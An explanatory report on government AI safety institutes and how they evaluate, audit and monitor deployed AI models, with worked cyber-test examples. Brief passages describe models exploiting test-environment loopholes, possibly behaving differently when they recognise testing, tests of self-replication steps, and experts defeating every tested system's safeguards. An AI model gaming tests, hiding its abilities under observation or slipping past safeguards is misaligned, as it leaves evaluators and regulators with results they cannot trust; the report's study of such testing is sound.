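# Government AI safety institutes and the auditing of deployed AI systems

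## Evaluation, audit and monitoring, and who does each

AI safety institutes are government technical bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom opened the first one in November 2023, and an international network of institutes now has nine countries and the European Union as members. Their staff test what an AI model can do, for example whether it can help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. They also test how easily a determined user can get past the protections the developer built in.

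Most institutes cannot order a company to do anything. An institute usually tests AI systems, and a regulator (an authority with legal powers over a field such as finance, medicines or data protection) decides what companies must do. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, does both.

Car safety in the United States works differently, as the Associated Press pointed out in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). One public body, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. In the United Kingdom and the United States, different bodies handle these steps for AI, and a test result can mean quite different things depending on which body has it.

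### Where the institutes came from

The UK government announced the first institute on 2 November 2023, during an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that ministers gave it the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, and left the search for new uses of AI in public services with the science department. They did not make the institute a regulator. The United States set up a counterpart inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, and in November 2024 both joined the new International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

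All three bodies have since dropped the word "safety". The British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better matched its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The government said in its press release, quoted by the trade publication eWeek, that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", whereas in 2023 its stated aim had been to explore all the risks. The change was probably smaller than the 2023 and 2025 statements suggest, because *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI wrote under its old name, already put chemical, biological and cyber misuse at the top of its list of priorities.

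The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. Lutnick presented the change as freeing innovators from censorship and regulation in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). An industry consortium attached to NIST dropped "Safety" from its name in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

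In autumn 2026 the American institute changed its name for the second time, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had signed an order in September telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI", as ExecutiveGov reported in *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The centre's tasks hardly changed. The list on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the one the U.S. Department of Commerce issued in 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The "SI" in the title of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on which the centre sought comments in November, therefore does not refer to a new or stronger class of machine.

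### How evaluation, audit and monitoring differ

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards can stop it from doing. NAAIMES, in *Best Practice* (2026), defines an evaluation more narrowly as a set of tasks presented to a model, and notes that others call this a benchmark.

An audit is an independent check of an organisation or product against a stated criterion, and it ends in a finding for which someone is accountable. Monitoring is the ongoing collection of evidence about a system while people use it.

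| | Evaluation | Audit | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it examine? | Behaviour on tasks that the tester chose | An organisation or product, including its records and procedures | A system in real use |
| Against what criterion? | None needed: a score can stand alone | A law, a standard or a published commitment | A baseline, or a trigger for action |
| Who may refuse? | The provider, unless a law compels access or the model is already public | The company, unless a law or contract requires the audit | The provider, which holds most of the records, unless a law requires it to collect or report them |
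| What follows? | A result | A finding that needs an answer | A warning, a repair or a new test |
| Who usually does it? | Providers, institutes, external evaluators | Private auditors, regulators | Mostly providers |

Here, "provider" means the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. An external evaluator is a tester outside both the provider and the government.

An audit differs from an evaluation most clearly in that it judges what it finds against a criterion. A tester can simply report that a model solved 15 per cent of a set of problems. If the company had promised in a published policy to hold back any model that solved more than 10 per cent, an auditor would compare the result with that limit, check whether the company held the model back, and report the failure if it did not. The audit may use the evaluation as evidence, but it also needs meeting minutes,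 release records and interviews.

A developer's refusal matters because much of the present testing depends on consent. CAISSI works through voluntary agreements with developers. Companies can also limit what private evaluation firms see, or do without them, as the Associated Press noted. Testers don't need consent when a developer publishes the trained network for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 in that form on 16 June 2026, and the American centre later assessed it, according to NIST. If a model is closed and nobody outside the company can access it, the provider can prevent testing by refusing, unless a law overrides the refusal.

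Institutes sometimes use the word "monitor" for repeated evaluation. The AI Security Institute described testing models after release to monitor how they perform "in the wild", but testers still write the tasks for those tests. Monitoring, as used here, records what real users and real systems do, including things no tester thought to try. Evaluation and monitoring can support each other, since testers can reuse pre-release test questions as a regular check after release and use patterns in complaints to decide what to test.

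### Models, systems and two kinds of deployment

A model is the trained network. A system is what users interact with, which includes the model and its instructions, tools, safeguards and interface. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and account controls meant to prevent misuse. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, compares the model to an engine and the system to the complete product around it.

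One of its examples shows why the difference matters for testing. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact. In a customer-service chatbot, the same weakness may produce a refund policy that the company never had. If the chatbot also has access to payments, it may send the wrong refund. A standard test of general knowledge could catch the invented fact, but the company would learn very little from it about how the chatbot handles refunds. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, makes a similar distinction between tests of a model's outputs alone and tests of the effects on users and connected systems.

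Institutes often test versions of a model that are never released to customers. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers frequently gave the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. The AI Security Institute has asked for a model trained only to be helpful, alongside the version meant for release, and for the means to switch safeguards on and off. This access is useful because if a model refuses to attempt a cyber-attack, the tester learns nothing about its ability to carry one out. But a test without safeguards shows only what could happen if the safeguards failed, so a separate test has to measure how hard it is to make them fail.

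A model or system is deployed when people outside the team that developed it use it. Internal deployment is use within the developing company, such as by engineers in other departments who let the model write and run code. Public release makes it available to customers or the public through an app, a paid connection to other software, or a download.

The institutes generally use "pre-deployment testing" to mean testing before public release. A company's own staff may already have used the model for weeks by then. Criminals outside the company cannot misuse the model while it is only available internally, but an AI agent (a system that carries out a chain of actions with little supervision) may still overstep its instructions on the company's own machines. It may do so with an employee's access rights and without the filters that customers get. Outsiders have little chance of noticing unless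 the company tells them.

### One test result in three uses

In a hypothetical evaluation, an institute receives a new model before release and has it attack a simulated company network. The model must get in through a web server, reach a second machine and copy a marked file. The testers switch off the model's safeguards, give it 40 attempts and count eight successes.

There are four steps between that count and a legal penalty. The test produces a raw result. The result supports a finding, which is a statement about the model. A judgement compares the finding with a criterion, and a consequence is what somebody then has to do.

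#### A research finding

The testers first have to confirm that the eight successes are real. NAAIMES warns that models exploit loopholes, such as a solution file left behind in the test environment, and asks evaluators to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of each attempt. Suppose the transcripts show that in three of the eight runs the model found a password list that the network's builders had forgotten to delete. The testers delete it, repeat all 40 attempts and count six successes.

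Six in 40 is 15 per cent, but with so few attempts the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from about 7 to 29 per cent by the Wilson method. The interval applies only to repeated attempts on this one network. The AI Security Institute found that performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so the team would need to test more networks before drawing conclusions about "hacking ability" in general.

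Evaluators have to record the exact version of the model, the prompts, the tools and the computing budget. These choices are part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, and weak elicitation gives a strong model a low score. Evaluators also have to record any sign that the model recognised it was being tested, since it might behave differently outside testing.

The finding is then that this version completed this simulated attack in six of 40 attempts, with these tools, this budget and its safeguards off. A researcher can publish that, and nobody has to take responsibility for it. The NAAIMES guidance covers roughly the steps up to this point. It does not cover how to interpret results, and it only partly covers tests of AI agents, such as this one.

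#### Advice to the company

The company cannot decide whether to release the model from the 15 per cent result alone. The institute has to add a risk model, an account of who might use the ability and how harm would follow. The AI Security Institute said that without one, "we cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks." For example, if the concern is an inexperienced criminal, tests that use expert prompts will overstate what that person could achieve.

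Evaluators then compare the result with a baseline. If a model already on sale completes the same attack in five of 40 attempts, the test does not show a reliable difference between the two, and the new release may add little danger. If every earlier model failed and a human professional needs two days to complete the attack, the new model's six successes look far more serious.

The testers should then try the system that the company plans to sell. Suppose it fails all 40 attempts with its filters on, but a tester then finds a rewording that gets past them. This may be the most useful finding for the company, because engineers can fix the gap before release. The institute's testing plan allowed a few days for automated tests, one to two weeks for work with some manual effort, and several weeks for full attacks by experts.

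There is still no agreed line between acceptable and unacceptable test results. The AI Security Institute hoped eventually to define in advance which results would put a model over a threshold. Until someone does, experts must judge the results, and the company may disagree with them. The company can repair the filter, delay the release or go ahead. A company that cooperates does not receive a certificate, because the institute considered the science too young to give confident assurance that a system is safe. The institute wrote that before February 2025 and testing has developed since, but a test by the institute still should not be read as approval.

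#### Evidence in an enforcement case

Suppose the company releases the model and a regulator opens a case. The regulator has to show that the company breached a legal duty that applied at the time, such as a duty to assess and reduce serious risks before release, because completing an attack in a simulation is not an offence.

The first gap in the evidence is that the institute tested an early version with the safeguards off, while customers received a later one with filters. The regulator must either test the released system or prove from the company's records that the differences do not matter. It then needs evidence of what the company knew, when it knew it and what it did. Gathering that evidence is closer to audit than to evaluation, and the institute's letter of advice may count for more than the success rate because it proves that the company had a warning.

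The company also has a right to answer and will want its own experts to repeat the test, but institutes limit what they disclose. The AI Security Institute wants to share enough to earn trust in its results without revealing its full method. The institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute has argued for maximum transparency but would still withhold sensitive cyber data and techniques for defeating safeguards. These limits are sound because publication could help attackers and spoil the test for later models. However, a court may give little weight to a score that the defendant cannot check. Confidential disclosure to the company's experts would partly meet this objection. It also helps that the AI Security Institute approves its methods and a draft report before the model arrives, which makes it harder to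 claim that the testers chose their measure after seeing the results.

A company that voluntarily gives a safety institute access to its unreleased model may stop doing so once the results can be used in a case against the company. Keeping the institute separate from the regulator protects that access, but the regulator must then produce much of the evidence again. The AI Office depends less on the company's goodwill because the AI Act lets it demand access for an evaluation.

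## What the national institutes have said they will test

The British and American institutes have each published an outline of what they test. Both concentrate on cyber-attacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and both say they assess models before and after release. The British programme also covers crime, AI agents that escape human control, and chatbots' influence on their users.

### The UK institute

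Three months after it opened, the UK institute listed four planned areas of testing in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). One was misuse, meaning cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons. The others were societal impacts (how people use AI systems and how the systems affect them), autonomous systems that act online with little supervision, and the strength of safeguards.

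AISI did not have the capacity to test every released model. It said it would choose models by estimating how likely they were to have dangerous abilities, based on the computing power used to train them and how accessible they would be. AISI has acknowledged that relying on computing power could miss some risky systems. These may include specialised scientific models, which it has since begun to examine. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but users could undo its effect by training the models further.

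AISI declines to certify any system as safe. It said in the 2024 statement that it does not guarantee the accuracy of its feedback to companies and takes no responsibility for their decisions to release systems. It called itself a secondary check, and it publishes only some of its findings.

In May 2025, after its change of name, the institute listed six areas in AISI's *Our Research Agenda*:

- **Cyber misuse:** attacks on computer systems, including critical national infrastructure.
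- **Dual-use science:** scientific abilities that help with legitimate research and could also help someone cause harm. The agenda gives no details of this work.
- **Criminal misuse:** help with crimes such as embezzlement and impersonation scams.
- **Autonomous systems:** harmful action by AI systems without meaningful human oversight.
- **Societal resilience:** risks that emerge as businesses, public bodies and individuals come to depend on AI.
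- **Human influence:** manipulation, deception and emotional attachment.

The programme still included safeguards, in a separate group of projects on solutions. *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), from techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, linked the agenda to a stronger focus on security. The order of priorities reflects that focus, but two of the six areas concern the everyday effects of AI on people and institutions.

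To test one of these areas, crime, AISI worked with other parts of government to write requests for technical help with various crimes. Some requests were openly harmful, and others could have had an innocent purpose. AISI reworded them to make a larger set, put them to a range of models and had another language model sort the replies into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. It runs tests of this kind before and after a model's release. AISI acknowledged that the tests were limited because they used only text, asked a single question at a time and measured whether the model would help, not whether the help would work.

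The societal resilience work is closer to monitoring than to evaluation. The institute planned to interview people, observe workplaces and collect data on how organisations use AI. It wanted to find out, for example, whether people rely too heavily on AI systems, whether unreliable answers endanger anyone's health, and whether many AI agents acting at once could destabilise a market. A laboratory test of one model would reveal little about most of these risks, because the harm depends on how many people use the system and what they use it for.

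AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives a better idea of what the institute has tested. It covers more than 30 systems over two years. On cyber tasks suited to an apprentice, the best models succeeded less than 9 per cent of the time in late 2023 and about half the time two years later. In chemistry and biology, the institute asked people without specialist training to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used a leading model had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a workable protocol than those who had only the internet.

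To test autonomy, AISI gave models simplified versions of the steps they would need to copy themselves across the internet, such as buying computing power. The best model completed fewer than 5 per cent of these steps in early 2023, and two models completed more than 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. AISI cautioned that completing the simplified steps does not show that a model could do the same in the real world. It had found no model attempting to copy itself unprompted.

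The institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, though some took much longer than others. For one model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a known weakness that would make it answer questions about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. The institute found less progress outside biology, so a company's success in blocking one kind of request is weak evidence that it can block others.

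The research on human influence used surveys and experiments. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and 4 per cent did so every day. In another survey, 32 per cent of chatbot users had asked about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. An experiment comparing chatbots with ordinary internet searches found almost no difference in how well informed people became.

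These results are useful to ministers who want to know how quickly the technology is changing, but much less useful to a regulator or customer deciding about a particular product, because the institute combined its results and did not name the models or companies. In 2026, however, AISI published separate results for several named models, including cyber tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

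### The US centre

The American centre has a shorter list of risks. NIST says it will concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign AI systems, including how widely other countries are adopting them and whether they contain backdoors (hidden ways in for an outsider). It also represents American interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome, a task that good testing does not require. Other governments may keep that task in mind when they read its assessments of foreign competitors.

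On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI said its agreements with developers allow the government to evaluate models before they are publicly available and provide for "post-deployment assessment and other research". They support information sharing and voluntary improvements by companies. Evaluators from across government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from different agencies, gives regular feedback.

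The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Other agencies probably play a large part in that work, since the centre's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations.

The centre had announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. After adding Google, Microsoft and xAI, the centre had announced agreements with five large American developers.

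The announcement does not define "post-deployment assessment". It could mean that the centre repeats its own tests after a model's release, which would show whether an update had made the model more capable or weakened its safeguards. It could also mean that the company hands over evidence from real use, such as records of attempted misuse. The centre would learn far more from this evidence about how people use the product, but the announcement mentions no duty on companies to supply such records or report incidents.

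CAISI also said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including evaluations of unreleased advanced models. That was the total up to the day of the announcement, so it did not result from the new agreements. The total does not show how many evaluations took place before a model's release, or how many led a company to change anything.

The centre can also reach AI systems already on the market through a memorandum it signed with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. According to NIST, the centre supports evaluation during procurement for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI tools. A government buyer can refuse a product that performs badly, so a test result may matter more to a supplier there than in a voluntary exchange.

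### Other countries

The other national members of the international network are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Their institutes differ a good deal in legal form.

South Korea's institute has the firmest legal basis. It opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute and lists its tasks, which include research on criteria and methods for safety evaluation. The institute is not a regulator, because the power to investigate companies and order them to correct breaches belongs to the minister.

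Japan's institute opened in February 2024 within a government agency for information technology. Its guide to evaluation covers ten topics, including fairness, privacy and security. Singapore's institute is a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Its guidance on testing complete systems shows that it is interested in how companies use models.

France set up INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in January 2025. INESIA coordinates existing public bodies and is not a separate legal entity. Its stated work includes national security risks, support for regulation, and the performance and reliability of AI models. One of its members, the computing research institute Inria, began a partnership with the UK institute in February 2024.

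Canada's institute opened in November 2024 and divides its research between academic projects and government-directed work. Australia announced its own a year later, to study both harms to people and the abilities of models. In May 2026 it agreed with AISI to work on best practices in evaluation and share research findings. Kenya has taken part in the network's joint tests, which have included Swahili. A joint exercise in July 2025 tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

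| Body | Legal standing | What it says it will test | Are released models or systems in scope? | Does it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Part of a government department, with no regulatory powers | Cyber, dual-use science, crime, autonomy, societal resilience, human influence and safeguards | Yes | Selected results, some without model names |
| US: CAISSI | Centre within NIST, working through voluntary agreements | Cyber, biosecurity and chemical weapons; foreign AI systems | Yes | Selected assessments, including several of Chinese models |
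| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Research institute with a role in the AI Basic Act | Safety risks; criteria and methods for evaluation | Yes, as the Act's duties on risk cover a system's whole life | Research and guidance |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Office within a government agency | Ten topics, including fairness, privacy and security | Yes, in guidance for companies that offer AI systems | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming |
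| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | University research centre with a government mandate | Complete systems as well as models | Yes | Guidance and results of joint tests |

India and China have comparable bodies outside the network. The Indian government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025 and spread its research across universities and other partners. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared the following month, brings together existing Chinese research organisations and presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. Germany belongs to the network only through the European Union, but it also works directly with the UK. The two governments issued a joint statement in June 2026 on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI.

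### Testing models that are already public

The clearest examples of testing after release involve open-weight models. Once the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) are public, the institutes can test the model without an agreement with the developer, and the developer cannot see what they try.

The American centre, CAISI, has tested a series of these models. In late 2025 it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on cyber work, software engineering, science and mathematics. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on an earlier model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. It evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and finished evaluating Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after that model came out (CAISI 2026).

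All of these models are Chinese, which fits the centre's instructions to report on foreign systems and international competition. The choice of tests fits them too, because a mathematics score gives some indication of how close a Chinese company is to its American rivals but very little indication of whether the model is safe to use.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall abilities on par with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber abilities on par with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The centre described the model's performance on safeguards and security as mixed.

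The UK institute reached a similar estimate with its own cyber tests. It said it chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were candidates for the strongest open-weight model in cyber work at release. It found them roughly level with closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, its developer can restrict access, watch for misuse and block accounts, but nobody can do this reliably once an open-weight model has the same ability. AISI has described the time between these two points as a buffer in which defenders can strengthen their systems. On its 2026 figures, that buffer is now about half a year or less for cyber-attacks.

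#### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released its next model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Before that date, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) issued a preliminary assessment of the model's cyber abilities. The model was already public, but nobody outside the company could download and alter it yet.

In one test, the evaluators gave Kimi K3 access to a simulated company network and had it attempt a 32-step attack. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. This shows that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 40 per cent.

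The evaluators had deliberately built weaknesses into the network, and nobody was defending it. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems if someone told it to and gave it a way in. On a separate set of 41 tasks, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 achieved a full exploit, which would let an attacker run their own code on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the leading American models did so on 20 of the tasks. Together, the tests suggest that Kimi K3 is useful for attacking weak targets but much less useful against software with no easy way in.

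AISI planned to test Kimi K3 again once the weights were released. Retesting matters because a user with the weights can train the model further or remove its refusals, and AISI has found that basic techniques do this cheaply. Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, TechInformed reported, so companies can now run the model on their own equipment.

If the institute finds a way past the safeguards of a closed model, the developer can repair them for every customer. The developer of an open-weight model has no control over copies that people have already downloaded, so the test results serve mainly to warn network operators, organisations considering the model, and governments.

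Institutes can also test closed models after release, through the same paid services that customers use. One reason AISI gave for doing so is that the results provide a baseline for judging new models. Neither kind of test covers the products that other companies build on a model, such as a bank's chatbot based on Kimi K3.

### Bias, consumer harm and ordinary reliability

The UK institute tested for bias at the start. In a study described in its 2024 statement, it invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model act as a friend and recommend a career for each. For a teenager interested in French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time when the profile included affluent parents, but only 13 per cent of the time when the parents were less affluent, in which case it usually suggested becoming a historian. The institute chose career advice because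 a biased answer could plausibly affect a person's future earnings.

Nobody in that study was trying to misuse the model, so safeguards against criminals would not have helped. The institute said in 2024 that it would build on this work. By May 2025, however, the government had said that the institute would not focus on bias, and bias was not among the six areas the institute listed that month.

AISI defended its priorities by citing three criteria: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it worse, and whether a government research body is the right one to deal with it. These are reasonable grounds for putting cyber-attacks and biological weapons first. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and other security bodies, and a consumer organisation could not easily reproduce its knowledge of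 those threats. The case for leaving out bias is weaker, because a popular chatbot may give the same poor career advice to millions of people, even if the damage to each is limited.

In the United States, the government gave a more political defence. Besides complaining about censorship and regulation, the Commerce Department said in 2025 that the centre would keep commercial AI secure to national security standards, as quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. NIST's published list of tasks for the centre mentions neither bias nor harm to consumers. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was content with the new name and welcomed that the centre would continue its core mission.

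The British programme still covers consumer harm. Besides its surveys on emotional support, the institute planned to study whether AI advice on health, relationships and careers leaves people better or worse off. In 2026 AISI published work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and found that the wording of a question affects it. It also released a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. The test covers five languages, in both text and speech.

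Ordinary reliability gets less attention. Either country's published results would be little help to a hospital that wants to know how often an AI tool misreads a patient's notes, or to a shop that wants to know how often its chatbot quotes the wrong price. A general test of the underlying model could not answer either question, but the institutes have staff who know how to design more specific tests, and France has made reliability part of INESIA's work.

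In *Safety first?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, raised the broader concern that most governments, including the UK's, had chosen not to make binding rules for advanced AI, that several had set up safety institutes instead, and that testing models had become the institutes' dominant approach. On that view, adding bias or reliability to the tests would solve only part of the problem, because a safety institute could report that a chatbot gives worse advice to poorer teenagers but could not make the company change it.

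## What makes a test sound enough for a regulator to rely on

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A test has internal validity if its score reflects the ability being tested rather than a fault in the set-up, and external validity if the result also holds outside the test. It is reproducible if other people who repeat it get much the same result.

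Government buyers have made less specific demands. The General Services Administration drafted a contract clause that would let the US government evaluate the AI systems it buys. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the tests would cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors the government chose. A buyer can leave its criteria open, but a regulator that penalised a company under a criterion it had never stated would probably lose in court.

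It also matters whose criterion the test applies. NTIA's *Purpose of evaluation*, from a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, distinguishes tests of a company's own claims from tests against independent criteria. Testing a claim is more likely to give a yes-or-no answer, and consumer protection law often already provides a remedy for false claims. If a company advertises that its chatbot answers 95 per cent of tax questions correctly, a regulator can test that figure. The regulator needs an agreed definition of "too dangerous" before it can show that a model is too dangerous to release.

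Testing methods are still unsettled. In January 2026 the American centre issued a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for tests that a computer runs and scores. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the centre asked readers which of the practices were already established and which were only emerging. A company's lawyers would ask the same about any test used against it. NIST's November draft on uplift (how much an AI system helps a person do something they otherwise could not) is open for comment until 22 February.

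### What a regulator needs beyond a research result

A company's experts may challenge a score in court, so a regulator needs comparable settings, a threshold stated in advance, complete records and results that others can repeat.

Repeating a test does not produce identical answers. Language models generate words partly at random. NAAIMES notes that answers vary even when the tester sets the randomness to zero, partly because of how a provider's computers group requests. A regulator can expect only a similar success rate over many runs.

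To compare models fairly, testers have to score them all in the same way. It is harder to decide whether to give them all the same prompt, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. If the regulator wants to know the most that each model can do, the testers should adapt the prompts to each one and record how much effort they put into each. Otherwise, a company whose model looks dangerous can complain that the testers did not try as hard with its rival's. The AI Security Institute has acknowledged that limited time makes this a problem for its own comparisons.

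A rule that sets a threshold also has to specify the test conditions. If it restricts any model that completes more than 25 per cent of simulated attacks, for example, it has to specify the simulation, the tools, the computing budget and whether the safeguards are on. It also has to specify what happens when a result is too uncertain to show whether the model exceeds the threshold.

The records have to show what the testers did. Besides the model version and the settings, NAAIMES recommends recording which company served the model and which version of the test code the testers ran, and keeping full logs of inputs and outputs. If another AI model graded the answers, the testers should keep its log too. With these records, a regulator can show that the model in the case is the one it tested, and the company's experts can look for mistakes.

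### From the question to the score

An evaluation should begin with a decision that somebody has to make. The AI Security Institute reports that INESIA, the French institute, advises testers to establish who will use the result and which results would change what that person does next. If the regulator would take the same action whatever the score, it doesn't need the evaluation. The testers then have to define what they are measuring in terms specific enough to test, such as "can break into an unpatched web server without human help" rather than "cyber ability".

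#### Building the tasks

The network's guidance covers only existing tests. It advises testers to read a sample of a test's questions before relying on it, and to check that the questions match the purpose, are neither too easy nor too hard to show differences between the models, and are unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

AISI writes many of its own tasks. In a common type of cyber task, called capture the flag, the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system, so a program can check whether it succeeded. AISI also wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for chemistry and biology and gave them to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology. Without that baseline, a regulator might mistake a model's score of 50 per cent for a poor result.

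#### Elicitation

Elicitation can greatly change a score. On one software engineering test in late 2024, AISI found that adding the best available tools and supporting software raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent. AISI has warned that its results may understate what models can do.

Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability. If testers try 30 prompts and report the one that worked best, part of its success is luck, and the prompt may fit only the questions they tried. NAAIMES therefore recommends splitting the tasks into three sets. The testers explore with two to five tasks, tune their prompts and settings on another 70 to 80 per cent, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent unseen until the final scoring. These shares are a rule of thumb, and a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning.

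#### Running and scoring

Many testers run their evaluations with Inspect, which the UK institute released as open-source software in April 2024. Inspect sends tasks to a model, lets it use tools, scores the answers and keeps the logs. It comes with many public benchmarks, as does Moonshot, a similar program from Singapore. Shared software makes it easier for a second team to repeat a test, but it doesn't show whether the test measures the right thing.

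NAAIMES advises starting with small runs to catch faults, such as a degraded model. A company that hosts a model may run a compressed version to save money, or limit how much text it accepts at once, and the tester may see only a lower score. Comparing early results with the developer's published scores can reveal the problem.

A program can score a multiple-choice answer or a captured flag. Testers often have another language model grade longer answers, using a marking scheme written by experts. They should also have people mark a sample of those answers and check that the model's grades match theirs.

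The way testers combine repeated attempts can greatly change the result. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of success on each try, it has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The higher figure is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, while the lower one matters more for a patient who asks a medical chatbot a single question. In related comments on NIST AI 800-2, researchers at Princeton argued that accuracy alone is not enough and urged NIST to treat reliability as a main aim of testing.

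#### Transcripts and uncertainty

Testers should read the transcripts of failures as well as successes. A model may have known the answer but presented it in the wrong format, or it may have refused without saying so clearly. In either case, the failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Nobody can read thousands of transcripts in full, so AISI has released tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, that help testers find the passages to read closely.

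The report should then give a range around each score. Canada's institute gives an example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry department. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent. Another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better, because the four extra answers could easily be due to chance.

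More refined methods account for some questions being harder than others. In NIST AI 800-3, a companion publication, CAISI applied one such method to 22 models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

One of AISI's cyber tests shows how much depends on the number of runs. The institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

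In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). In May, the institute reported that a version saved later in the model's development had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

The success rate had doubled, which looks like a large improvement. The table gives the 95 per cent Wilson interval for each result, which is roughly the range of underlying success rates that fit the count. The last two rows show the intervals if the same rates held over 50 attempts.

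| Version | Attempts finished | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11 to 60% |
| Later checkpoint, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31 to 83% |
| Early version, hypothetical | 15 of 50 | 30% | 19 to 44% |
| Later checkpoint, hypothetical | 30 of 50 | 60% | 46 to 72% |

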